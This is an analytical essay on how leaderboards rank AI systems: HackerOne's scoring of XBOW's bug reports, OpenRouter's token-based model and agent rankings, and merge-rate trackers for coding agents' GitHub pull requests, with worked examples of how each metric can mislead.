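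Only one board combines all three measures. It covers the last 90 days, and HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* gives the formula:

score = reputation × Signal percentile × Impact percentile

A percentile is the share of eligible researchers whom someone outscores. It can't exceed 100%, but reputation has no ceiling, so the number of reports can still decide the ranking. Suppose the two researchers in the example had the same Impact percentile, and the first ranked at the top for Signal. The second would still lead unless their Signal percentile was below about 5%, because 140 is roughly 5% of 3,000.

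HackerOne also uses this board to hand out work. Higher-ranked researchers have a better chance of being invited to private programmes, where fewer people are searching. In HackerOne's example with four researchers, the first has a 40% chance of receiving each invitation and the fourth has a 10% chance. Researchers who file many reports can therefore gain access to more targets, which lets them file still more. The 90-day window limits this advantage. Long's *Introducing The 90 day Hacker Leaderboard and Revamped Invitations* explains that before it, newcomers had to compete for invitations with people who had spent years collecting points.

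### What became of XBOW's reports

XBOW published the outcomes of its reports, which few competitors on any leaderboard do. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the outcome categories it lists add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Points per report, current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | +7 |
| Triaged | 303 | +7 |
| Duplicate | 208 | usually 0 or +2 |
| Informative | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if withdrawn by the sender |
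| New | 33 | none yet |
| Pending review | 125 | none yet |

Companies had accepted 433 reports by resolving or triaging them. That is 41% of the total, or 49% of the 886 reports that had received a verdict. Duplicates are hard to classify because many describe a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Excluding them from the 886 raises the acceptance rate to 64%. Each rate is based on several hundred reports, so chance moves it by only a couple of percentage points, far less than the choice of denominator does.

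The company also wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue, but by its own figures, owners had closed 209 reports as informative and hadn't yet judged another 158. In the company's defence, many of the informative reports concerned programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw, such as those in other firms' software, so the flaws may have been real. The company's own staff had also withdrawn most of the 36 not-applicable reports.

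The points for these outcomes depend heavily on the version of the rules. If triaged reports count, the 433 accepted reports are worth 3,031 points before bounties. If only resolved ones count, as in the original scheme, the figure is 910. Most of the triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw without going on to fix it. (Some programmes of this kind now award no reputation at all, so 3,031 may be too high.)

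Under the current rules, XBOW's figures imply a Signal of at least 6.5 out of 7. Counting its 209 informative reports would lower that to between 4.4 and 4.8.

None of these figures measures successes per attempt. Signal is calculated per report, and XBOW files no report when it tests a system and finds nothing. A researcher who looks at 1,000 systems and sends in four valid reports gets the same perfect Signal as one who looks at four systems and finds a flaw in each. The company didn't publish how many systems XBOW had tested, or how many flaws it had missed that others later found. XBOW's record is good evidence that its reports were often right, but it doesn't show how thoroughly XBOW searches.

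### Many flaws or serious ones

Critics mostly accepted that the flaws XBOW found were real but questioned how much they mattered. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Prins said that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. The high-impact flaws he had in mind are gaps in how a business operates, which an AI can recognise only if it understands what the application is for. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's profile and called its finds "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, thought that such tools do well on flaws that are easy to test for and confirm, and that finding these is useful work.

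CyberScoop also reports a score of around 17 for XBOW, which must be its Impact, since its reputation was far higher. A bounty below the programme's average adds 10 or 15 points and one above it adds 25 or 50, so an Impact of 17 means most of XBOW's bounties were below average. This fits Prins's comment to CyberScoop that XBOW resembled the researchers who earn a living from many small bugs.

XBOW's severity figures make its work look more serious, but the company didn't show how many of the high and critical ratings belonged to accepted reports. Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of its reported flaws as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low, so 296, or a third, were high or critical. These ratings cover 885 flaws, more than twice the 433 reports that companies had accepted. At least 452 of the ratings must therefore belong to reports that were duplicates, informative,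 not applicable or still waiting for a verdict.

Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, rejected the criticism and promised to publish examples of more complex finds. The company had already named one, a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, the security firm Palo Alto Networks' product for giving staff remote access to company networks. The flaw affected more than 2,000 host computers. It shows that XBOW could find something serious in widely used software, but one example can't show how often it did. Readers couldn't learn that from the leaderboard either, because its totals combined serious finds with all the others.

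Money was another complaint. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounties so far had brought in less than it cost to run the system. A human researcher who lives on bounties can't work at a loss for long, but a startup with investors can, and every report it pays for this way adds to its reputation. XBOW's place on the board therefore depended partly on its budget. But XBOW also started at a disadvantage, because it was new and had no old reports awaiting a decision. Established researchers enter each quarter with such reports, which bring in points later.

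In August 2025 the company announced that XBOW had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, the company's head of security, Waisman (2025), took this as proof that an AI can perform at the highest level of security research, and wrote that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard. The result supports the narrower conclusion that XBOW could find many flaws that companies accepted, with few enough bad reports for its score to keep rising. That was a new achievement in 2025. But because the score is a sum, it can't show that XBOW was better than the best human researchers at finding the flaws that matter most.

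### Individuals and collectives

HackerOne responded by splitting the leaderboard into individuals and collectives, with XBOW among the collectives. Its *Hacking in the Age of AI* presents the change as a way to separate individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives". Prins gave CyberScoop a reason that had less to do with AI. He said plenty of researchers use AI, but XBOW is a company with several people and venture funding behind it.

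The split deals with that complaint, since a person working alone no longer has to outscore a funded company to lead a board. But it doesn't separate human work from AI work, so a person who runs several agents overnight can still appear on the individual board next to someone who works by hand. In a survey cited in a HackerOne press release (2025), 70% of researchers already used AI tools. Wordfence, a security company that runs a bounty programme for WordPress software, asks researchers whether AI helped with each report. Its paper *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) shows that the share answering yes rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by the following spring. These answers are self-reported, so the true share may be higher.

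The collectives category is just as mixed, since it can include both a few friends who share their findings and a company with a large computing budget. The board doesn't adjust for the number of people or the money spent. Both boards still rank by the same scores, so the busiest individual has the same advantage over other individuals that XBOW had over everyone.

HackerOne could have gone further by showing accepted reports per system tested or per dollar spent. But only the researchers know how many systems they tested and how much they spent, and few of them have a reason to share this. Signal and Impact are already available, and HackerOne calls them central to how it recognises quality. But sorting the main boards by these averages would put lucky researchers with few reports at the top, as any ranking by raw success rate does.

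### AI bug hunting in late 2026

AI no longer finds only shallow flaws. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that XBOW had used AI to combine three flaws in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack that could run code on a Windows computer. The work took six days with a publicly available OpenAI model, and the headline valued the result at $250,000. Google has fixed all three flaws. The attack goes well beyond the surface material that Koran saw on XBOW's profile in 2025. But people worked with the model, so the result is weaker evidence of what an agent can do alone.

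People still had an edge in some comparisons. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that in tests on Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking, teams with AI solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them. In November 2026, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that AI is good at finding familiar kinds of bug at scale but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Prins had made much the same point a year earlier. HackerOne's business depends on a crowd of researchers, so Sprague has a reason to stress what people add. Payments to researchers in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year before, which gives her view some support. But most of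 those researchers now use AI too, so the rise doesn't show how much of the work was human.

Flaw counts now exceed anything on the 2025 leaderboard. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to advanced models for finding flaws, uncovered at least 129,000 verified ones between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Of these and another 5,500 from separate scans of open-source software, more than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined 300 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic or the project and found that attackers had exploited only two. The low number isn't clear evidence against the project, because it could mean either that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or that owners fixed them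 in time.

Companies now have more trouble handling reports than getting them. According to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave*, the number of reports on HackerOne has more than doubled since new AI tools came out in February 2026, and some are duplicates or impossible to verify. HackerOne (2026) found that companies had cut the average time to fix a flaw from 135 days to 62 over two years, yet the backlog of valid, unfixed reports grew by 131%. Analysts at the software company Elastic spend most of their time on reports they end up closing as informative or not applicable. Reports closed as informative don't lower a researcher's Signal.

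Some programmes have begun to restrict who may report. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme after such a flood. Node.js, a widely used open-source project, now accepts reports through HackerOne only from people with a Signal of at least 1.0, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. A researcher whose counted reports are all either valid or not applicable meets that threshold if at least half are valid.

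Submitting more reports isn't enough to reach this threshold, but someone with a short record can reach it by luck. A person whose reports are valid 30% of the time has about a 35% chance of having at least two valid reports among their first four, which is enough to qualify. A newcomer who has submitted three reports, all valid, has no Signal yet and has to contact the Node.js security team another way.

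## OpenRouter: rankings by tokens and users

OpenRouter is a company that gives developers a single connection to hundreds of AI models from dozens of providers. A developer's program sends a request naming a model, and OpenRouter passes it on and charges for it. This lets the company see how much text each model handles, and it publishes the totals as rankings. Chinese news outlets report on the leaders every week. The rankings count every token, whether or not anything useful came of it, whereas HackerOne awards points for a report only after a company accepts it.

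OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* ranks models by how many tokens they processed over the past day, week or month. The total includes the prompt (the text sent to the model) and the completion (the text the model writes back). A second ranking orders apps, many of them agents, by how many tokens they sent through the platform.

In September 2026 OpenRouter stated on its page that these rankings "measure adoption, not quality", and that a token total is not a count of requests, users or spending. By late October it had reworded the notice without changing its point.

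### Two top tens

The September page also listed models by their scores on the Intelligence Index, with which Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks. These were the two top tens, with token data up to September 15:

| Rank | By tokens (trillions) | By index score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Luna (17.4) | Claude Fable 5.1 (53.4) |
| 2 | Hy4 preview (13.6) | Qwen3.8 Max (53.4) |
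| 3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (11.5) | GPT-6 Astra (52.8) |
| 4 | GLM 5.3 Flash (11.4) | Claude Opus 5 (50.7) |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (8.0) | Claude Fable 5 (49.7) |
| 6 | MiMo-V2.5 (8.0) | GPT-5.6 Sol (47.1) |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 (4.3) | Qwen3.8 Max 0902 (45.4) |
| 8 | Hy3 (4.3) | GLM 5.3 (44.9) |
| 9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, free (3.4) | Grok 4.6 (44.4) |
| 10 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2.4) | Kimi K3 (43.8) |

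No model is in both lists, though this is partly a coincidence of timing. GLM 5.3, eighth on the index, had been ninth by tokens nine days earlier, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

The lists have since begun to overlap. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, and Claude Opus 5.5 and several GPT-6 models took the top five places, the Chinese technology site DoNews reported in *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. Claude Opus 5.5 was also sixth by tokens in the week of November 23 to 29, according to *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (刘, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which had scored only 32 on the revised index, led that week with 100 trillion of the platform's 252 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as Claude Opus 5.5.

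The same DeepSeek model had processed 65 trillion tokens the week before. Its version number hadn't changed, so a sudden improvement in ability probably doesn't explain the 54% rise. Some of its earlier growth had come from developers leaving its predecessor, who could switch without changing any code because DeepSeek offered the new version through the existing access point. DoNews found that in the week to November 1, the new version's tokens rose by 43%, but the combined total for the old and new versions rose by only 22%.

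### What a token total consists of

An agent's token total is the product of four quantities:

tokens = users × sessions per user × turns per session × tokens per turn

Here a session is one piece of work and a turn is one call to the model. Competence affects the total only indirectly. It may raise the total by bringing people back more often, but it may also lower it by reducing the number of turns the agent needs to finish.

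The number of turns matters more than it seems to, because a language model keeps no memory of earlier calls. The harness usually resends the whole history each time. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, including the model's last reply and the results of any commands it ran. The first prompt then has 2,000 tokens, the second has 4,000 and so on. After n turns, the agent has used

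prompt tokens = 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

That is 420,000 tokens for 20 turns and 1,640,000 for 40. An agent that needs twice as many turns for the same job uses 3.9 times as many prompt tokens, so it would rank above the more efficient agent by tokens even with a third as many users.

Harnesses that shorten old history weaken this effect. With prompts capped at 20,000 tokens, the totals fall to 310,000 and 710,000, and the ratio falls to 2.3. Long sessions can also be a good sign, since an agent may take 40 turns because someone trusted it with a harder job, but the token total doesn't show why a session was long.

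Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average completion from about 150 to 400. Prompts therefore make up roughly 94% of the tokens. Programming prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens, so a coding agent can easily outrank, by tokens, a translation app that serves many more people.

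Counting requests instead of tokens changes the results considerably. In late October, Tencent's Hy4 preview ranked fifth by tokens, with about 5% of the platform's weekly total, but all of Tencent's models together received only 1.8% of requests, according to OpenRouter. In the chart's bracket for short requests, Typesafe's Jev 1.13 led all the named models with 603 million requests in a week, but it wasn't among the top ten by tokens.

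Equal token totals may not mean equal amounts of text. OpenRouter takes its counts from each provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable.

### Cached tokens

Providers usually reuse cached results for the resent history instead of processing it again, and they charge less for the reused part of a prompt. OpenAI discounts these tokens by up to 95%.

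OpenRouter's rankings appear to count cached tokens in full. A sample response in OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* lists 10,339 prompt tokens, 10,318 of them from the cache, and 60 completion tokens. The rankings sum prompt and completion tokens, so this request would add 10,399 tokens to the total, even though only 81 of them were new.

The two-agent example shows how this affects a ranking. The last row of the table applies the full 95% discount to all the old history, assuming the provider caches it all. The row excludes completions and any charge for cache storage.

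| | 20 turns | 40 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| New tokens | 40,000 | 80,000 | 2.0 |
| Prompt tokens counted | 420,000 | 1,640,000 | 3.9 |
| Equivalent in full-price tokens | 59,000 | 158,000 | 2.7 |

Excluding cached tokens from the count would roughly halve the advantage the slower agent gets from its extra turns. Some advantage would remain because the slower agent still reads and produces more new text for the same result.

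### Free models

In August 2026 an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, free for a limited time. Three days after its launch it was level with the leader in the weekly ranking, at 11.6 trillion tokens, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026). Users could not have chosen it for its maker's reputation, and they had had hardly any time to test it. Most of its early use was probably due to curiosity and the fact that it was free.

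Two other models launched in the same way that year, and the three fared very differently once their makers identified themselves. Ox Alpha was GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ranked second by tokens at the start of November. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 dropped out of the weekly top twenty after the company revealed that it had made the model, though DoNews notes that OpenRouter wasn't Meituan's main sales channel.

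MiniMax's M3.1 Flash gives the clearest measure of how charging for a model affects its use. It processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion in the next, a fall of 55%. Two weeks later it processed 3.38 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*, about three-quarters less than in its last free week. Usage recovered slightly the following week, to 4.29 trillion. Some of the decline after the first paid week may be due to fading novelty or new competitors. The customers who stayed are better evidence of the model's usefulness than the much higher token count from when it was free.

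OpenRouter helps readers allow for this by ranking free variants separately and labelling them. But Space Bunny Alpha, the anonymous trial version of M3.1 Flash, was third in the monthly ranking in late October with no label showing that it had been free.

Aubakirova and colleagues ran into the same problem and left xAI out of their chart of programming use by company because xAI had given its models away for a time. Programming had often made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens, but role-play and academic questions took a larger share after some consumer apps began to offer an xAI model free in late November 2025. Free access can therefore change a model's mix of tasks as well as its token total, which makes it harder to compare the model even with its own earlier record.

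### Agents that OpenRouter can't see

The app ranking comes closest to a public ranking of agents by use. In September, Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, led with 1.61 trillion tokens. Claude Code followed with 0.79 trillion, and the coding agents Kilo Code and Cline had 0.48 and 0.41 trillion.

An app appears in this ranking only if its developer adds a line identifying the app to each request. OpenRouter's *App attribution* explains that developers can also keep a new app off the public list. The ranking therefore covers apps whose developers wanted or accepted the publicity.

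A bigger gap in the rankings is traffic that never reaches OpenRouter. Claude Code normally connects directly to Anthropic, and Codex to OpenAI, so the rankings include only users who have redirected them through OpenRouter. Agents built to work with models from many companies have more reason to use a service like OpenRouter. Hermes Agent's two-to-one lead over Claude Code therefore doesn't show which has more users, let alone which works better.

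The same gap affects the ranking of models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* notes that the totals leave out other kinds of use, including the model companies' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that firms run on their own machines. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that many people run small models on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this and say that total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

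The order of the agents also changes quickly. OpenClaw, an agent that works through messaging apps, led OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* in March 2026 but was eighth by September. Claude Code reached first place in October and lost it to Hermes Agent a week later. Agents improve over such periods, but their relative abilities probably didn't change that fast.

Counting people instead of tokens would solve some of these problems. A customer whose agent runs all night would count once, however much history the agent resends. But a company that already has a popular app can sign up millions of people for its agent by adding a button to the app, and many of them may never give the agent a second task. Download counts include automatic installations. GitHub stars are weaker evidence still, because a person can give one with a single click without having run the software. The AI Agent Index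 uses stars as an entry requirement for open-source projects, but anyone who controls enough accounts can produce them in bulk.

### The case for usage data

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued that OpenRouter's rankings could become a very good evaluation. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes his reasoning that OpenRouter's customers have real work to do, run their own private tests, can switch models easily, and lose money if they choose badly. Their choices therefore reflect some combination of ability and cost, and a model's maker can't easily prepare for thousands of private tests.

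This is a strong argument for paying attention to what customers choose, but a token total is a poor way to add up their choices, because a firm that processes a million times as much text as another counts a million times as much. Willison, a software developer, made the related objection that one large customer could shift the ranking by changing models. The tenth-placed model in September processed 2.43 trillion tokens, about as many as 1.5 million of the 40-turn sessions described above would use. A large company that runs agents automatically could plausibly run that many sessions in a week. Counting each paying customer once, or limiting how much any one of them can add, would follow Karpathy's reasoning more closely.

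Usage data can also show whether people keep using a model. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and checked how many came back later. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. Their explanation is that these models were the first to handle certain jobs well enough, so the people with those jobs stayed.

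A model can have a high token total and low retention. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most heavily used models in the study, with about two-thirds of the usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet every group of its users left at a high rate.

But staying with a model doesn't prove that it is the best one available. The researchers note that customers build their systems around a model and then find it hard to switch. Some may have stayed despite knowing of a better option. The researchers also had no access to the text of requests or answers, so they couldn't check whether any of the work had succeeded. Most of them worked for OpenRouter, which benefits if people take its data seriously.

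The evidence is mixed on how much customers choose by price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that across models, a price 10% lower went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that demand depends little on price. But the more expensive models are often better, so customers' preference for quality can offset their preference for low prices in this comparison. The fall in M3.1 Flash's traffic when its free period ended is more direct evidence, because the model stayed the same while its price changed. It suggests that some customers care a great deal about price. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis by a little-known benchmarking site, concluded that by April 2026 the market was following price, not quality.

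If a cheap model and an expensive one can both do a job reliably, there's no reason to pay more. A high token total may therefore mean that a model offers the best value for a large amount of routine work.

### Ranking by money spent

Ranking by spending fixes several of these faults. Free use adds nothing to the total, cached tokens count at their discounted price, and a customer who pays ten times as much for a model presumably expects more from it.

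Ranking companies by estimated spending instead of tokens also changes the order a good deal. Codesota estimated spending by multiplying each company's tokens by the average price of its models. Over four weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens but 46.3% of the estimated spending, while DeepSeek had 6.3% of the tokens and 0.9% of the spending. What customers actually paid may differ from these estimates, but moderate errors in the prices would not explain so wide a gap.

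OpenRouter publishes figures for spending by type of task. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money customers spent on writing code, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was sixth with 5.2%, although it processed about nine times as many tokens across the whole platform. Ranked by spending, the order of the models looks more like that of the Artificial Analysis index. Splitting the figures by task also keeps role-play and translation from affecting a comparison of coding models.

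Spending still doesn't measure competence. If two models do the same work equally well and one charges ten times as much, the expensive one gets ten times the spending per job. A company that cuts its prices can fall in the ranking while offering customers a better deal. Wasted turns also still raise the total. In the example above, the agent that took 40 turns would bring in 2.7 times as much money for the same finished job, as long as its customers didn't leave. Total spending, like total tokens, also grows with the number of customers.

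OpenRouter also publishes the median cost of a session, which doesn't depend on how many customers an agent has. It separates sessions by harness, so a developer can compare what two harnesses cost with the same model, and can restrict the comparison to sessions of similar length. This makes the median cost the most useful of these figures for someone who has to pay for an agent. But an agent that gives up after three turns also has a very low cost per session. To distinguish it from an efficient agent, a buyer needs to know how many sessions ended in finished work, and usually only the customer, not OpenRouter, knows whether a session did the job. Some benchmarks account for this by reporting the cost per solved task. Aubakirova and colleagues similarly suggest that the market is moving from the cost of a token to the cost of a successful result.

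## PR Arena: counting and merging coding agents' pull requests

OpenRouter can't tell whether a coding session ended in finished work. GitHub offers better evidence, because anyone can see what happened to an agent's pull requests to a public project. Each request lists every changed line. Automatic tests usually run, other people can comment or ask for revisions, and someone with permission then merges the change or closes the request. Coding agents can do everything before the decision to merge or close.

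PR Arena ranks agents by these requests. Albert Avetisian runs it, and Willison (2025), in *aavetis/PRarena*, describes a script that searches GitHub every three hours for requests credited to each agent. The site then charts how many each agent opened and what share ended in a merge. Willison had started to build the same thing himself, and on October 1, 2025 he published his own count:

| Agent | Opened | Merged | Share merged |
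|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1,900,000 | 1,600,000 | 84.2% |
| Copilot (GitHub) | 247,000 | 152,000 | 61.5% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 146,000 | 123,000 | 84.2% |
| Jules (Google) | 35,400 | 27,800 | 78.5% |

By merged requests, Codex leads Claude Code by 13 to 1. By the share merged, they tie.

### What a search can find

The totals depend on how easily each agent's pull requests can be identified. Copilot's and Jules's are easy to find because they come from the agents' own bot accounts. Codex and Claude Code usually work through the user's account, so a search has to look for a label or a standard phrase. Willison warned that his method would miss most of Claude Code's work. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a similar tracker, found slightly more Codex requests than he did, about 2.08 million, but only 17,009 from Claude Code, about an eighth of his count. The two trackers cover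 somewhat different periods, but different search rules probably explain most of the gap in the Claude Code figures.

Claude Code has since overtaken Codex. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a monthly report by Amplifying, counted 1.9 million new public pull requests from Claude Code in the week of November 23, 2026, and 286,000 from Codex. It counted 170 from Copilot and 9 from Jules, down from 12,025 and 23,134 four weeks earlier. Two agents from different companies are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month, so Amplifying has probably lost the signal it used to identify their pull requests. This also happened in November 2025, when an older signal stopped working and Codex briefly seemed to disappear.

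Even when the signals work, the number of pull requests doesn't reliably show how many people use an agent. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed professional developers between May and July and found that about twice as many used Claude Code at work as used Copilot. In late October, Claude Code's marked pull requests outnumbered those of Copilot's agent by about 130 to 1. Much of Copilot's use happens inside code editors or in companies' private projects, where it leaves no public pull request.

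### Private and public failures

A merge rate removes most of the effect of volume only if failed attempts count equally for every agent, and those of Codex and Copilot don't. Codex shows its work to the user and opens a pull request only once the user approves. Copilot opens a draft, a request marked as unfinished, without waiting for approval. A user can therefore discard a bad result from Codex without leaving a public trace, while a bad result from Copilot usually stays on record.

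Suppose users give two equally good agents 100 tasks each, and each agent produces 60 changes worth merging. Users of the first agent privately discard 30 of the 40 bad results and open 70 pull requests. Maintainers merge the 60 good ones, for a merge rate of 86%. The second agent opens all 100 as public drafts, so its merge rate is only 60%. The 26-point gap is slightly larger than the 23-point gap between Codex and Copilot in Willison's count. Opening public drafts could therefore account for the entire gap between Codex and Copilot, but this can't be confirmed from the public record, which omits the results that Codex users discarded.

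PR Arena tries to correct for this by also counting "ready" requests, which exclude drafts, as SourcePulse's *PRarena* explains. Copilot's merge rate on PR Arena's chart was above 90%, the highest of any agent, compared with 61.5% of all its requests in Willison's count. The two rates imply that about a third of Copilot's requests were still drafts. But failed drafts that users abandon never enter the ready count, so the correction hides Copilot's failures much as private work hides those of Codex. Neither rate measures successes per task assigned, which the companies that run the agents could calculate from their own records.

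Requests that are still open cause a separate problem. LogicStar divides merges by closed requests, on the grounds that an open request is neither a success nor a failure. Dividing its merge counts by all opened requests gives different results:

| Agent | Share of closed requests merged | Share of opened requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93.4% | 86.6% |
| Jules | 93.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Code | 87.3% | 78.0% |
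| Cursor | 83.7% | 55.0% |
| Copilot | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 74.1% | 62.0% |

Cursor falls from fourth place to last because about a third of its requests were still open. LogicStar's argument makes sense for a request opened yesterday, but less sense for one ignored for six months. A tracker could avoid the choice by taking all the requests opened in one month and checking them again three months later.

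People's own pull requests had a merge rate of 80.3% by LogicStar's method, lower than the rates of four of the six agents. LogicStar warns against reading merge rates as a measure of competence, because the amount of human approval before a request differs so much between agents. Read that way, the rates would imply that those four agents are better programmers than the average person on GitHub.

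### Documentation, bug fixes and performance work

Most of the detailed research uses AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) counts 930,292 requests in one release. A smaller selection has 33,596 requests, dated December 2024 to July 2025, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars each.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, took 7,156 closed pull requests from this selection, keeping only those on which an account other than the creator's had commented or left a review. Acceptance varied greatly by task type. Maintainers merged 84.0% of chores (routine upkeep), 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance work. An agent's merge rate can therefore rise just because it is given more documentation to write.

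Codex had the highest overall merge rate, 77.9%, and Devin, from the company Cognition, had the lowest, 61.6%. But on tests, code that checks other code, Devin led Codex by 64.7% to 59.6%. Pinna and colleagues compared the agents in pairs within each task type, which gave 64 comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below about 5%, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 64. Devin's lead on tests did not meet this stricter threshold. Only six differences did, five on bug fixes and one on new features.

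The other 58 comparisons don't show that the agents were equally good, because some groups were tiny. Claude Code had only 139 pull requests in total, and its top rate on documentation, 92.3%, comes from 12 merged out of 13.

Reweighting is a way to compare agents that had different tasks. It applies each agent's merge rates to the same mix:

reweighted rate = sum over task types of (share of the common mix × agent's merge rate on that type)

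Suppose agents D and E have made 100 requests each, and the common mix is half documentation and half bug fixes.

| Agent | Documentation merged | Bug fixes merged | Raw rate | Reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 63 of 70 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 78% | 70% |
| E | 17 of 20 (85%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 69% | 75% |

D's reweighted rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%. D leads by nine points before reweighting and trails by five afterwards, although a hundred requests per agent are too few to be sure of E's five-point lead. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. D is better at documentation and E at bug fixes, so D leads only if documentation makes up more than 75% of the work. A buyer should weight the rates by the mix of tasks the agent will face.

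In Pinna and colleagues' data, task mix probably explains little of the gap between Codex and Devin. Documentation's share of an agent's pull requests ranged from 8.6% to 16.9%. Maintainers accepted documentation about 16 points more often than new features, so going from the lowest share to the highest by replacing features with documentation would raise an agent's overall acceptance rate by only 1.3 points. Other task types could add to this, but the largest difference was within bug fixes, where maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's.

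Timing explains more of the gap between Devin and Codex. Devin's records start in December 2024, when its merge rate was around 60%, while Codex's start in May 2025. In the 11 weeks for which all five agents have records, Devin's rate is 68.0% and Codex's is 79.9%, so the gap narrows from 16 points to 12.

### The receiving repository

The same change can take a week to merge in one repository and a minute in another. Russo studied how much of the variation in agents' results comes from such differences between repositories. His main measure was resolution time, the hours from opening a pull request to merging or closing it. Resolution time is a different outcome from rejection, since people can reject a request quickly or merge it slowly.

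He used a multilevel model, which estimates how far each repository's typical result lies from the overall average and how widely requests vary around their own repository's typical result. The intraclass correlation compares the two:

intraclass correlation = variance between repositories / (variance between repositories + variance within repositories)

In Russo's example, one repository resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another takes 20, 40 and 80 hours. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the waits within each repository are close together and the two repositories are far apart, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.9. If the typical waits stayed the same but the longest wait in each repository were fifty times the shortest, the correlation would be roughly 0.5.

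Across 392 repositories, 39% of the variation in how long agents' real pull requests took to resolve was between repositories, even after Russo accounted for the agent, the type and size of the change, and the repository's popularity, language, size and age. The 95% interval is wide, from 24% to 52%.

Waiting times vary partly because hardly anyone looks at some requests. In the AIDev selection, 57.7% of merged agent requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Merged requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. An agent whose users merge immediately will have short waiting times whatever the quality of its code.

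Requests from the same repository also carry less information than the same number from separate ones. For an average taken over repositories with m requests each, the equivalent number of independent requests is

effective number = number of requests / (1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation)

With 20 requests from each of 50 repositories and a correlation of 0.39 within repositories, the 1,000 requests provide about as much information as 119 independent ones. A comparison of agents' average waiting times that treats all 1,000 as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

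For rejection, Russo found an intraclass correlation of about 0.25. This doesn't show that repositories matter less for rejection than for waiting time, because the figure comes from a different kind of model, one suited to yes-or-no outcomes. He also compared agents' requests with people's in 280 of the same repositories. The variance between repositories was larger for agents' requests, by a factor of 1.76 for resolution time and 2.39 for rejection. Knowing the repository therefore helps more in predicting the outcome of an agent's request than of a person's.

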